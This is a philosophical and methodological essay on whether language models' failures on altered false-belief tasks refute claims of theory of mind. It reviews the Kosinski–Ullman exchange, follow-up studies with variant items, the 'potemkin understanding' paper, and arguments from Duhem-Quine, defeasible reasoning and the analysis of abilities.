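# Whether failure on altered versions of a task refutes a claimed cognitive ability

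## A false-belief test, a claim, and eight altered versions

A large language model is a computer program that continues a passage of text by computing how probable each possible next word is. Engineers train it to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing, adjusting it when it is wrong. They then train most models further to follow instructions. Engineers don't program the resulting skills individually, so researchers have to test a model to find out what it can do.

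To test a model, a researcher types in some text, called the prompt, and either reads what the model writes next or looks at the probabilities it assigns to possible completions. After "The bag is full of", for example, a model might assign 90% to "popcorn", 5% to "chocolate" and the rest to other words.

Many of the prompts come from psychology. A researcher takes a task that psychologists use to measure an ability in people, often children, and gives it to the model in writing. If the model passes, the researcher may credit it with the target ability, meaning the one psychologists designed the task to measure. Critics often reply by giving the model a variant, an altered version of the task, to see whether it still passes. When the model fails, they conclude that it never had the ability.

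Researchers have argued in this way over analogies, school arithmetic and planning puzzles, but the exchange that set the pattern was about theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to others and use them to predict behaviour. It began in 2023 between Michal Kosinski of Stanford University and Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard. The overview *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) still discusses it.

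### Two tests of false belief

Psychologists often test theory of mind with a false-belief task, which asks what a character with a mistaken belief will think or do. If the belief were true, a child could say what the character thinks just by stating the facts. When it is false, the child has to keep what she knows separate from what the character believes. There are two classic kinds of false-belief task.

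Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the unexpected transfer task in 1983. In its best-known form, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Where will Sally look for it when she comes back? The right answer is the basket, although the marble is no longer there.

Perner, Susan Leekam and Wimmer then introduced the unexpected contents task in 1987. The experimenter shows the child that a container holds something unexpected and asks what someone who has not looked inside will think it contains. If a crayon box is full of sweets, for example, the correct answer is crayons.

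Someone could pass either task by a shortcut, a way of getting the items right without using the target ability. For example, they could follow the rule "people in these stories are always wrong" without tracking anyone's beliefs. A true-belief control guards against this by using a story almost identical to the original, except that the character knows the truth, so anyone who follows the rule answers incorrectly.

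### Kosinski's claim

In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (February 2023), Kosinski gave both tasks to nine language models. Research assistants who did not know his hypothesis wrote 20 new stories for each task, so that the models could not have memorised them.

In one of the contents stories, Sam finds a bag she has never seen before. It is full of popcorn, but the label reads "chocolate". She cannot see inside, and she reads the label. Kosinski followed the story with three separate prompts and recorded how GPT-3.5, then OpenAI's newest model, completed each one. When the prompt had Sam open the bag and look inside, the completion for what it was full of was "popcorn" (100%). When the prompt began "She believes that the bag is full of", the completion was "chocolate" (99%). In the third prompt, Sam is delighted with her find because she loves eating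 something, and the completions were "chocolate" (82%) and "popcorn" (14%). Kosinski added this prompt because stories often mention a person's belief when it is wrong, so the word "believes" could have given the answer away.

In his example of a transfer story, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves for work, and John comes home. GPT-3.5 answered that the cat was in the box (100%), that John thought it was in the basket (98%), and that he would look for it in the basket (98%).

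Kosinski took several precautions. The popcorn story uses the words "popcorn" and "chocolate" equally often, so word counts favour neither answer. Every task had a reversed version, with chocolate in a bag labelled "popcorn", for example, or the cat ending up in the basket. A task counted as solved only if the model answered all six prompts correctly, three for each version. He also shuffled the words of each of the two example stories 10,000 times. GPT-3.5 produced the right pattern of answers for about 3% of the shuffled popcorn stories and 11% of the shuffled cat stories. Guessing between the two words would give 12.5%.

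These checks are evidence against explanations based on memorised stories or word counts. They do little to rule out a rule that people are always wrong, because the reversed stories still involve false beliefs. The closest thing to a true-belief control was an extra passage in the cat story, in which Mark moves the cat while John is present. The probability that John would look in the old place dropped from 80% to 10%, which is encouraging but comes from a single story.

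GPT-3.5 solved all 20 transfer tasks and 17 of the 20 contents tasks, which Kosinski reported as 93% and compared with the performance of nine-year-old children. The January 2022 version had solved 70%, and models from before 2022 did badly or failed. Nobody had set out to build theory of mind into these systems, so Kosinski suggested that a "ToM-like ability" may have emerged as a byproduct of their growing skill with language. He added that the alternative was that the classic tests do not measure theory of mind in people either.

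The ages made the result easy to repeat, but they deserve less weight than the scores because they depend on which studies of children are used for comparison. In the February version of Kosinski's paper, a score of 70% corresponded to seven-year-olds, while in the March version the same model with the same score was on a par with six-year-olds.

### Ullman's eight variants

Ullman (2023) replied the same month in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. He altered the popcorn story and the cat story in four ways each, so that the character knows the truth or at least has no reason to hold the false belief. He kept Kosinski's set-up but tested only GPT-3.5, reasoning that weaker models would fail wherever the best one did.

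The table gives the probability of the wrong answer for each variant, with the probability of the other answer in brackets. The two prompts for the popcorn story are "She believes that the bag is full of" and "She loves eating". The prompts for the cat story are about what the character thinks and where he will look.

| What Ullman changed | Wrong answer | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
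| The bag is made of transparent plastic | chocolate | 95% (0%) | 36% (58%) |
| Sam cannot read | chocolate | 98% (0%) | 78% (15%) |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her the bag holds popcorn | chocolate | 97% (2%) | 81% (13%) |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | chocolate | 87% (10%) | 63% (35%) |
| Both of the cat's containers are transparent | first container | 94% (0%) | 90% (2%) |
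| The cat sits on the containers instead of in them | basket | 97% (0%) | 74% (25%) |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat, and John believes him | basket | 97% (0%) | 94% (3%) |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat himself | basket | 99% (1%) | 54% (43%) |

On 15 of the 16 prompts, GPT-3.5 favoured the wrong answer, usually by a wide margin. It completed the stories as if they were the originals. The last variant is perhaps the most informative because it adds no new object or phone call. In it, Mark moves the cat to the box and both men come home later, but the model still assigned a 99% probability to Mark thinking that the cat was in the basket.

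The model's only right answer came from the transparent bag story. It gave 95% to chocolate when asked what Sam believes, but 58% to popcorn when asked what she loves eating. These completions are inconsistent as a description of one person's state of mind, but they fit a wider pattern in the table. In every row, the wrong answer is less probable on the second prompt than on the first. In the popcorn story, the prompt itself may be the reason, because the probability of "chocolate" also fell between the two prompts in Kosinski's original, from 99% to 82%. That wouldn't explain the fall from 99% to 54% in the question about Mark, because both prompts had given 98% in the original cat story. Kosinski's own worry about the word "believes" may explain it, since a prompt that announces somebody's thoughts may make the model more likely to complete it with a mistaken one. This is only a suggestion,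 because there was just one story per variant.

Ullman tried some of the obvious repairs to the stories. The model still made its error about John when the story said that he looks carefully around the room, and when the containers were opaque but the cat's tail stuck out of the box. It made similar mistakes when John asked Mark to move the cat and Mark agreed. Some of the items are harder to interpret than others. If Sam cannot read, she has no evidence for popcorn either, and Ullman asks only that she should not believe there is chocolate. He allowed that the model might have failed on the change from "in" to "on" because of its grasp of the scene or of spatial relations, and not because of its theory of mind.

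He also corrected an error of his own. The first version of his paper reported, as a finding about theory of mind, that GPT-3.5 failed the transparent-bag version on both prompts, including "loves eating". As far as he could tell, the "loves eating" failure came from a typing slip that put two spaces instead of one before the sentence in which Sam finds the bag. With the extra space, the model gave "chocolate" 53%, against 39% for what must be the correct answer, "popcorn" (the paper prints "chocolate" twice). With a single space, "chocolate" got 36% and "popcorn" 58%.

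The correction doesn't overturn the main result for that variant, because the gap between 95% and 0% is so wide. But the closer figures in the table, such as the 54% for where Mark will look, deserve little weight. Kosinski's scores came from the same model and the same kind of prompt, so some of his successes may also have depended on equally small details.

Ullman concluded that theory of mind had "probably not" emerged in these models. He argued that the starting assumption should be sceptical and that revealing failures should outweigh a high average, much as one failed long multiplication would count against a machine that might have memorised its tables. His evidence was eight items built on two stories. He did not choose the items at random, he says he tried more cases than he describes, and he did not report how people do on them. The items show that GPT-3.5's success on the two original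 stories did not carry over to closely related versions. They do not give a failure rate, and they concern a model that OpenAI has long since replaced.

### From eight items to 183

Estimating a rate requires more items, which Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2024) wrote for *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to hints from its owner, and it reflects their suspicion that models' apparent theory of mind might be similar. They started with Kosinski's 40 stories and wrote up to four variants of each, following Ullman's patterns, with one author writing and another checking. For the contents task, they also added stories in which the label is correct. This gave them 183 items, 110 for the contents task and 73 for the transfer task.

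They tested the models under somewhat different conditions from Kosinski's. Each model saw one worked example from another test, to show the format, and then chose from a list of answers. They scored the two questions about the character's belief and ignored the one about the facts. The most capable model they tested was the March 2023 version of GPT-4.

GPT-4 scored 97.5% on Kosinski's original transfer stories. It scored 83.3% on versions where someone tells the character where the object has gone, and 68.8% on versions where the question is about the person who moved the object. It scored 0% when the containers were transparent and when the objects were on the containers instead of in them. An older model, davinci-002 from January 2022, scored 66.7% and 71.4% on those last two versions, respectively.

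With two containers to choose from, a model guessing at random would be right about half the time, so a score of 0% indicates that GPT-4 was doing something systematic. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because Shapira and colleagues repeated the runs several times with similar results. The natural guess is that GPT-4 recognised the outline of a false-belief story and gave the false-belief answer every time. Shapira and colleagues also mention that GPT-4 sometimes replied "none of the above" or "both", which earned no credit and may account for part of the result.

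The categories are small. If the 73 items include all 20 of Kosinski's transfer stories, the four alterations share the other 53, about 13 each. The paper's text is hard to use for the contents stories because it lists transparent containers both among the categories where the newer models improved and among those where they declined. It is clearer about two other changes. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT in early 2023, scored well below earlier models when the label was unreadable or the character had written it herself.

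Averages hide these results. GPT-4 answered 75% of all the questions correctly, even though it answered none correctly in two categories. The older davinci-003 answered 79% correctly.

Shapira and colleagues read the pattern as reliance on shallow shortcuts and guessed at two sources. People seldom write down the obvious, so a model trained on their writing may tend towards surprising continuations rather than a story in which Sam sees popcorn and believes it is popcorn. Training a model to be helpful may also lead it to treat every detail in a prompt as relevant, including a label that nobody in the story can read. The researchers conceded that asking GPT-4 to reason step by step might well have raised its scores, but they wanted to test the claim as Kosinski had made it, without such prompting.

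They also stated the critics' principle more bluntly than Ullman had. They wrote that a model failing at least one theory-of-mind task does not have theory of mind in general, and that success on one task does not prove that it does.

In the 2023 preprint of the paper, Shapira and colleagues also reported re-running Kosinski's code. GPT-3.5 scored 85% or 87.5%, depending on how a borderline answer is counted, compared with the 93% Kosinski had reported. The difference is two or three stories, too few to change the overall result.

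### The controls in the published study

Kosinski meanwhile revised his study, and the August 2023 version, *Theory of Mind Might Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, paired each false-belief story with three true-belief controls. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the final version in November 2024 under a title that no longer included "emerged", *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*.

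In the cat story, for example, John's belief is true in all three controls. In one, he is still in the room when Mark moves the cat. In another, he is away, but Mark phones to tell him where the cat is now, and John believes him. In the third, Mark takes the cat out, plays with it and puts it back where it was. Kosinski then reversed the false-belief story and its three controls, which made eight scenarios, and followed each with one prompt about the facts and one about the belief. A model solved the task only if it got all 16 prompts right. Picking at random between the two words would give it a 1 in 65,536 chance of doing so. A model that assumed people are always wrong would pass the false-belief story and its reversal but fail the other six scenarios.

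Under this rule, GPT-4 solved 75% of the 40 tasks, including 90% of the contents tasks and 60% of the transfer tasks. Kosinski judged this to be on par with six-year-olds, based on an analysis that pooled 178 studies of children. His scoring was stricter than the usual scoring for children, so the comparison does not favour the model. GPT-4 can also handle ordinary false-belief stories other than his. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024) compared GPT-4 models with 1,907 people and found that the models identified false beliefs at human level or sometimes above it.

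GPT-3.5, the model behind the original claim, solved 20% of the tasks. In less than two years, Kosinski, who had made the claim, lowered his assessment of the model from the level of a nine-year-old to below that of a three-year-old. It had solved 90% of the original items and 60% after he revised them on reviewers' advice, then 20% once he added the controls. He takes the last drop as a sign that the older models had relied on superficial patterns, but stricter scoring could explain all of it without any special weakness on true beliefs. The controls raised the number of prompts per task from four to 16. If a model gets a batch of four right 60% of the time, does no worse on the control batches, and makes independent errors, it will solve 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 13%, of the tasks, which is less than GPT-3.5's 20%. A model that always predicted a mistaken belief would have solved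 none. On the same assumptions, GPT-4 must have been getting each batch right about 93% of the time.

The new design rules out the simplest objection, at least for GPT-4, that the model expects everybody in such stories to be wrong. In a letter to the journal about the study, Damian Pang and three co-authors accepted that the controls were meant to exclude simple heuristics, but asked for tests of other explanations, such as learning by association (Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*). The controls also overlap with Ullman's variants, some of which include characters who learn the truth from someone they trust. But they include no transparent container, no cat on top of a box, and no question about the person who moved the object.

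The two sets of GPT-4 results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. They roughly agree where they overlap, since GPT-4 mostly handled stories in which the character has been told the truth, both in Kosinski's controls and in the test by Shapira and colleagues, where it scored 83.3%. It scored zero only in categories that Kosinski did not test. The comparison is loose because Kosinski used the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and had it complete sentences, while Shapira and colleagues used the March version and had it choose from a set of answers.

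Kosinski objected that Ullman had picked two of the 40 tasks and shown eight failures, which is weak evidence of how often the model fails. He also argued that a model might fail on a transparent bag because it does not grasp what "transparent" implies, just as poor children once failed an item on an intelligence test because they did not know what a regatta was. On this view, the variant adds an auxiliary demand, something a task requires besides the target ability. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that the transparent container requires some knowledge of physics, which a blind baby would presumably lack too. They add that the models also failed on items the researchers regard as "pure" tests of theory of mind, which involve nothing transparent.

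## The argument from a failed variant, premise by premise

Kosinski's complaint about transparent bags is an objection to one step in the critics' argument. The critics rarely write the argument out in full, but it goes like this:

1. A system that has an ability passes every task that requires only that ability and others the system has.
2. The variant is such a task.
3. The system robustly fails the variant, which means that it keeps failing over repeated runs, rewordings and items of the same kind.
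4. So the system lacks the ability.

The conclusion follows from the three premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of them. Ullman comes close to stating all three. He writes that his changes shouldn't matter to an entity that has theory of mind, which is premise 1 applied to his own items. He also writes that the changes keep the principles of theory of mind intact, which is roughly premise 2. His evidence for premise 3 is GPT-3.5's wrong answers. Kosinski objects to premise 2.

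### What would support or defeat each premise

Premise 1 is a claim about what it is to have an ability, so testing the model can't settle it. The best evidence comes from people who plainly have the ability. The premise is reasonable if they pass altered versions of a task nearly every time, and false if they often fail them. The word "every" makes the premise too strong, since someone who can multiply will occasionally say that 7 × 8 is 54. Critics can change it to "nearly every" without undermining their argument, because premise 3 requires a failure that recurs, and a slip usually doesn't.

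The long multiplication in Ullman's example is 213 × 261. Many people who know the method would also fail to do it in their heads, because they would lose track of the intermediate results. Nobody would conclude that they can't multiply. The problem requires working memory as well as multiplication, so premise 2 is false in their case.

Premise 2 combines two claims: that the variant still requires the target ability, and that the system has whatever else the variant requires. Researchers can test for the other requirements separately, for example by asking a model whether someone can see what is inside a clear plastic bag. Such tests still matter when a variant is demand-preserving, meaning that it requires the target ability and adds no auxiliary demand that the original lacked. Critics suspect that the model passed the original by a shortcut, and if so, it may never have met the original's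 other demands. A model that matched the cat story to a familiar pattern might have no grasp of where the cat is, and it could fail the variant for that reason alone. Ullman allows for this possibility when the variant changes "in" to "on".

Premise 3 is the easiest to check, since researchers only have to run more tests. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), a study of whether models apply concepts consistently, re-ran 200 of its test items five times each with identical prompts. On average, 92% of the runs agreed with the most common verdict. The lowest possible figure for five runs and two verdicts is 60%. The results were stable over repeated runs, but the check does not cover rewordings, which also matter. Ullman found that an extra space could turn a right answer into a wrong one.

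### Neptune and Vulcan

Scientists face the same choice of what to blame whenever a prediction fails. In the early nineteenth century, astronomers noticed that Uranus was not following the path that Newton's theory of gravity predicted. That prediction also depended on other assumptions, including one about how many planets there were. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and gave up that assumption. They supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus and calculated where it had to be. In September 1846, astronomers found Neptune less than a degree from the predicted position.

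Le Verrier tried the same approach with Mercury, whose closest point to the Sun shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. He proposed another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the Sun, but this time the error was in Newton's theory. Nobody found Vulcan, and Einstein's general theory of relativity later explained the shift without it.

Philosophers call the general point the Duhem-Quine thesis, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine. Their arguments differ greatly in scope, as *The Duhem-Quine Thesis and Underdetermination* explains, but only Duhem's basic idea matters here. According to *The Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, a draft encyclopedia article, a single hypothesis has observable consequences only when scientists combine it with other beliefs, such as beliefs about how their instruments work. A failed prediction therefore shows that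 something in the combination is false, but not which part.

The hypothesis that GPT-3.5 has theory of mind is in the same position. It predicts success on the transparent-bag story only if systems with an ability reliably use it (premise 1) and the model has everything else the story requires (premise 2). When the model fails, a defender can keep the hypothesis by rejecting either premise.

Still, not every such defence is a good one. Astronomers proposed Vulcan for the same kind of reason as Neptune, and they told the good proposal from the bad one by looking for the planets. Asking a model separate questions about see-through containers would be a similar check on Kosinski's suggestion about "transparent". Correct answers would count strongly against the suggestion. Wrong answers would give it some independent support and make the failed variant much weaker evidence about theory of mind.

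### Three conclusions from one failure

Critics often draw three conclusions from a failed variant without separating them: that the original success no longer supports the claim of ability, that the model passed the original by a shortcut, and that the model lacks the ability. All three appear in Ullman's paper. He describes the original successes as susceptible to small changes, suggests that the model may be fixated on a pattern in which people look for things where they aren't, and concludes that models have not yet learned anything like theory of mind.

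A distinction that the philosopher John Pollock draws in *Defeasible Reasoning* helps to separate them. Pollock studied inferences that are reasonable but that new information can overturn. Suppose someone has seen many swans, all white, and concludes that all swans are white. Then Herbert, an ornithologist, tells her that some aren't. Pollock calls this a rebutting defeater, because it is a reason to think her conclusion false. Next Simon, who is very reliable, tells her that Herbert is incompetent. An incompetent ornithologist can still be right by luck, so Simon has given her a reason to stop relying on Herbert's statement but no reason to think it false. Pollock calls this an undercutting defeater.

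Kosinski inferred an ability from a score, and a failed variant can undercut that inference. GPT-3.5 answered "basket" both for John, who had last seen the cat there, and for Mark, who had moved it out. If the model tends to answer "basket" whatever the character knows, its right answer about John is poor evidence that it tracked John's belief. It may still have that ability.

This conclusion needs the least support. A critic can draw it without premise 1 and without proving that the model used a shortcut, as long as a shortcut is a serious possibility. But it still depends on why the model failed. If a model fails the transparent-bag story only because it doesn't know what "transparent" implies, its success on the opaque bag is as good evidence as it was before. The question about Mark avoids this problem.

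To conclude that the model used a shortcut, a critic needs evidence about how it reached its answers. The usual evidence is that the model makes the errors a particular shortcut would produce, as GPT-4 seemed to when it scored 0% on the transparent containers. But a model can use a shortcut and still have the ability. Most adults, for example, answer 7 × 8 from memory, although they could work it out by adding seven eights.

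Of the three conclusions, only the one that the model lacks the ability requires all three premises. It is also the only one that rebuts Kosinski's claim, since the other two leave open whether the claim is true.

Defenders can use undercutting evidence too. When Kosinski says that the model may not understand "transparent", he gives a reason not to rely on the failure, but no reason to think that the model has theory of mind. Someone who accepts both his point and the critics' point about shortcuts should return to their view before either test. For Ullman, that is a strong presumption against theory of mind, because people readily see minds in anything that appears to act with a purpose. He could therefore lose the argument about transparent bags and still conclude that the model probably lacks theory of mind, but his conclusion would then rest on that presumption rather than on the variants.

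Philosophers disagree about how undercutting works. Scott Sturgeon has claimed that an undercutting defeater has force only when combined with a belief about what the original belief was based on, while Casullo (2018), in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*, defends Pollock's account. The dispute makes little difference here, because Kosinski openly based his claim on the test scores.

### Why a variant is not a replication

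None of these conclusions is that Kosinski misreported his scores, but an online atlas of replications could easily give a reader that impression. The atlas, run by the Framework for Open and Reproducible Research Training (FORRT), has an entry for *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*, the published version of Kosinski's study. The entry lists Ullman's paper as the study's only replication and gives the outcome as "failed".

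A replication repeats a study's procedure to see whether the result recurs. Ullman kept Kosinski's set-up but changed the stories so that the original answers became wrong. GPT-3.5 could pass every repeat of Kosinski's test and still fail all of Ullman's items. The critics need the original result to be real, because they argue that the model passes one version of a story and fails another. The closest thing to a replication was Shapira and colleagues' re-run of Kosinski's code.

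The entry also pairs Ullman's result with the wrong version of Kosinski's study. Ullman was responding to the first draft, but the version in the atlas reports its best results for GPT-4, which Ullman did not test.

Whoever made the entry may have been thinking of what psychologists call "conceptual replications", which test the same hypothesis by other means. Ullman himself describes his method as "directed perturbations" and his subject as the robustness of Kosinski's findings.

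### The argument from success

Kosinski's own inference needs just as much scrutiny as the critics'. It has a similar form:

1. Only a system with the ability would get this score.
2. The model got this score.
3. So the model has the ability.

The critics assume that a system with the ability will pass, while this argument assumes that a system that passes has the ability. Neither assumption implies the other. A researcher could accept both, or think that only failures are revealing, which is close to the position of Shapira and colleagues.

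To support the assumption that only the ability would produce the score, researchers have to think of other ways to produce it and rule them out, as Kosinski tried to do with his shuffled words and true-belief controls. They can easily miss one. The Winograd schema challenge, for example, asks what a pronoun refers to. In one item, a tree crashes through the roof of a house, and the owner has to get "it" removed or, in the other version, repaired. "It" is the tree in the first version and the roof in the second. Presumably only a model with commonsense knowledge could get both right, but Science News' *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests* reports that the items turned out to contain statistical cues.

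The assumption may also hold for people but not for models. Ullman thinks this avoids Kosinski's choice between crediting the models with the ability and doubting the tests, because people judge others both by their behaviour and by what they know of the process that produced it. If a motion detector plays a recording that says "have a nice day", ignoring it isn't rude, although ignoring a person who said the same thing would be. Children learn from far less text than models do, and there are reasons to think that their minds are built differently, so a test could be good evidence about a child but weak evidence about a model.

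### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that tests designed for people are valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do.

Mancoridis and colleagues start with why exams work for people. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will define the haiku wrongly and make the same mistake in every haiku she writes. Because people misunderstand a concept in only a few regular ways, an examiner can catch every misunderstanding with a few questions. They call a minimal set of such questions a keystone.

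"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines an interpretation of a concept as a function that marks each relevant piece of text as valid or invalid. C is the correct interpretation, and H is the set of interpretations that people might have. A set of questions is a keystone if C is the only interpretation in H that gets all of them right. A model has "potemkin understanding" if its interpretation gets the whole keystone right but differs from C on some other text. By definition, no person can have potemkin understanding.

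So if M and H are the same, a keystone is a valid test for models. It doesn't follow that such tests are valid *only* if models misunderstand as people do. A model might misunderstand haiku in a way no person would, but if it also defined haiku wrongly, the exam would detect the misunderstanding. For a test to be valid, it is enough that no incorrect interpretation in M produces correct answers to all the questions, which is the first premise of the argument from success.

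Mancoridis and colleagues then looked for potemkins in seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, all since overtaken by newer models. They chose 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias. They treated a correct definition as the keystone, and the models gave one 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, they asked it to classify examples, write an example under certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit the concept.

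In two further tests, each of nine models judged its own work. In one, the model wrote examples and non-examples of a concept and later classified each one. In the other, it wrote new questions related to ones it had answered correctly, answered them, wrote a subtly wrong version of each answer, and then graded both versions. The researchers doubled the error rate where guessing would be right half the time, so a score of 1 means no better than chance.

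| Task | Rate reported | Errors or mismatches before doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Writing an example | 0.40 | 40% (not doubled) |
| Editing an example | 0.40 | 40% (not doubled) |
| Judging its own examples | 0.22 | 11% |
| Grading its own answers | 0.62 | 31% |

Another version of the paper by Mancoridis and colleagues gives the overall classification rate as 0.44, but both versions list the same rates for the seven models, which average 0.55.

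These figures show that a correct definition was a poor guide to whether these models could apply the concept. But to conclude that the models did not understand the concepts, Mancoridis and colleagues need the same premises as Ullman, and their version of premise 1 is extremely strict. It requires a model's interpretation to match the correct one on every text, so even a slip counts as a misunderstanding.

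Premise 2 is doubtful for some of the tasks. The writing task in literary technique also required the model to meet three randomly chosen constraints, such as writing about gratitude, using no adverbs and including the word "gravity". In game theory, the model might have to produce a zero-sum game with specified payoffs and no repeated numbers. It could understand zero-sum games and still get a payoff wrong or repeat a number. Two models failed every writing task in game theory, while Claude 3.5 failed none in the psychology of bias, so the difficulty of the task mattered.

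The main published criticism is a post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*. It points out that students memorise definitions without being able to use them, so a definition may not be a keystone even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues had anticipated part of this. When they required some correct classifications as well as the definition, models did only modestly better on ten further questions. But a model apparently had to get all ten right to count as understanding the concept, and a model with a 90% chance of getting each question right, with independent errors, would do that only 35% of the time.

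The post also objects to the source of the psychology items, which were 40 Reddit posts from r/AmIOverreacting. Three psychologists hired online judged whether each one showed a given bias, and agreement between two of them was enough. The models made classification errors most often on these items, and some of those errors may be reasonable disagreements with the psychologists.

The post is partly mistaken about the doubling of the error rates. It halves every figure to undo the doubling, which gives an error rate of 20% for writing and editing. The researchers doubled only the classification rate in that part of the study, so the correct figure is 40%.

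The most serious gap is that people weren't tested on the same items, a control the post also asks for. Mancoridis and colleagues say that no person would produce the models' combination of right and wrong answers. They support this with a selection of mistakes that they think people who understood the concept wouldn't make. If people who can define a slant rhyme also misclassify a quarter of the examples, we can learn little from the results about how models differ from people.

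The researchers also took models' inconsistent judgements of their own examples as a sign of incoherence, meaning that a model holds conflicting versions of the same concept. But a model that agrees with itself may not understand the concept any better. OpenAI's o3-mini scored only 0.03 for incoherence, yet it had a rate of 0.66 when grading its own answers, which was worse than average.

Mancoridis and Hitzig tested this on 491 concepts with ten models, most of them newer, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Consistency still varied widely. In one test, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then had to solve it. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13. They also found that the more consistent models more often repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed, even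 after the researchers controlled for scores on a medical exam. This finding is tentative because it rests on only ten models, and within any one model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes about it.

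## What a claim of ability asserts

Kosinski concludes that GPT-3.5 may have theory of mind, and Ullman concludes that it probably doesn't. Whether they contradict each other depends on what "has theory of mind" means. Someone who says that a model has an ability could mean at least four things:

- It gives the answers that people give.
- It works out its answers in the way that people do.
- It would reliably succeed if it tried, over some stated range of conditions.
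- It has the ability to some degree, which could be small.

A model could satisfy one of these claims but not another. For example, a program that looks up products in a stored table gives the same answers as someone doing long multiplication but doesn't work them out the same way.

### Matching answers and matching methods

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, argue that much of the disagreement comes from confusing the claim about answers with the claim about methods. They describe theory of mind as a step from what someone does to what is in their mind. Given an action A, a person attributes a mental state M and a model attributes a mental state M′. If theory of mind is behaviour-matching, the model has it when M′ is the same as M. If it is computation-matching, the model has it only if the procedure it uses to get from A to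 M′, called f′, is the same as the procedure f that people use to get from A to M.

Psychologists disagree about what f is. On the classic account, people have something like a theory of how beliefs and desires lead to actions, and they run it backwards to infer the beliefs and desires behind an action. Others think that people simulate the decision they would make themselves, or that they read mental states more directly from what they can see. Computation-matching therefore has a stricter version, which requires both that the model use the human procedure and that this procedure be a theory.

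Hu and colleagues use the mirror test to show why matching answers may not be enough. A researcher puts a red dot on the forehead of a child or an animal and shows the subject a mirror. If the subject touches its own forehead and not the reflection, the researcher concludes that it recognises itself. Suppose an engineer programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot passes the test, and the engineer announces that either the robot recognises itself or the test doesn't measure self-recognition in people. Neither has to be true, because people may pass the test in a different way from the robot. Kosinski offered a very similar choice about the classic false-belief tests.

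Hu and colleagues think that researchers who credit models with theory of mind mostly rely on behaviour-matching, while critics use variants to argue about computation. If so, both sides could be right. Hu and colleagues prefer computation-matching because nobody could test every behaviour that theory of mind makes possible, just as nobody could list every multiplication problem. They recommend tests that keep a principle fixed while the situation changes. For example, researchers might train a model on scenes where a character saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking around a pit, then test it on scenes where the character goes through a hole in a barrier.

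### Whether the distinction settles the dispute

The diagnosis fits Ullman better than Kosinski, who seems to have meant more by theory of mind than matching human behaviour. Kosinski suggested that the classic tests might not measure theory of mind, which would make no sense if having it just meant giving the right answers on them. His defence of the model in the transparent-bag case also implies that a model can give an answer no person would give and still have the ability.

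A bigger problem is that altered versions of a task also test behaviour. If people say that Sam believes the transparent bag is full of popcorn and GPT-3.5 says chocolate, the model has failed to match people on that story. A critic can point this out without saying anything about how the model computes its answers. The defender can keep the claim that the model matches human behaviour only by limiting it to stories like the originals. The disagreement is then about which stories the claim should cover.

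If someone stuck a red dot on a wall, the robot would touch its own forehead, and a child presumably wouldn't. The robot's rule looks like self-recognition only while the tests are all alike. Two methods could in principle give the same answers on every possible test, in which case no altered version of the task could distinguish them.

A robust failure does count against a claim of computation-matching, because the same method applied to the same information should give the same answer. But the critic still needs premise 2, because a model that misread the story could apply the human procedure to the wrong facts. Hu and colleagues accept that tests can fail to measure theory of mind under either definition. They also acknowledge that it is unclear what would make two computations "the same" when one is a pattern of activity spread across a network and the other is a psychologist's description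 in symbols.

The distinction resolves some disagreements. Someone who says GPT-4 scored as well as six-year-olds doesn't contradict someone who says it doesn't reason as six-year-olds do. But in the dispute over Ullman's variants, the distinction mostly shifts the disagreement to which stories a claim of ability covers and what those stories require besides that ability.

### Succeeding when one tries

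The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes the most prominent philosophical proposal, the conditional analysis, on which someone has the ability to do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. The analysis explains why a child who refuses to answer a question hasn't shown that she can't answer it.

The conditional analysis of ability has well-known counterexamples in both directions. Keith Lehrer imagines being offered a bowl of small red sugar balls when he has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. He would take one if he chose to, but he can't bring himself to choose, so the conditional is true of him although he lacks the ability. A good golfer who misses an easy putt is the reverse case. She tried and failed, so the conditional is false of her, but she presumably has the ability to make the putt.

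A critic who concludes from one wrong answer that a model lacks an ability may be making the same mistake as someone who sees a golfer miss one putt and says she can't putt. Defenders of the conditional analysis can reply by distinguishing general from specific abilities. A trained tennis player at the service line with a racket and ball has the specific ability to serve. When she is miles from a court with no racket, she has only the general ability. The golfer may have lacked the specific ability to putt when she missed, but she kept the general one. Claims about what a model can do are usually about general abilities.

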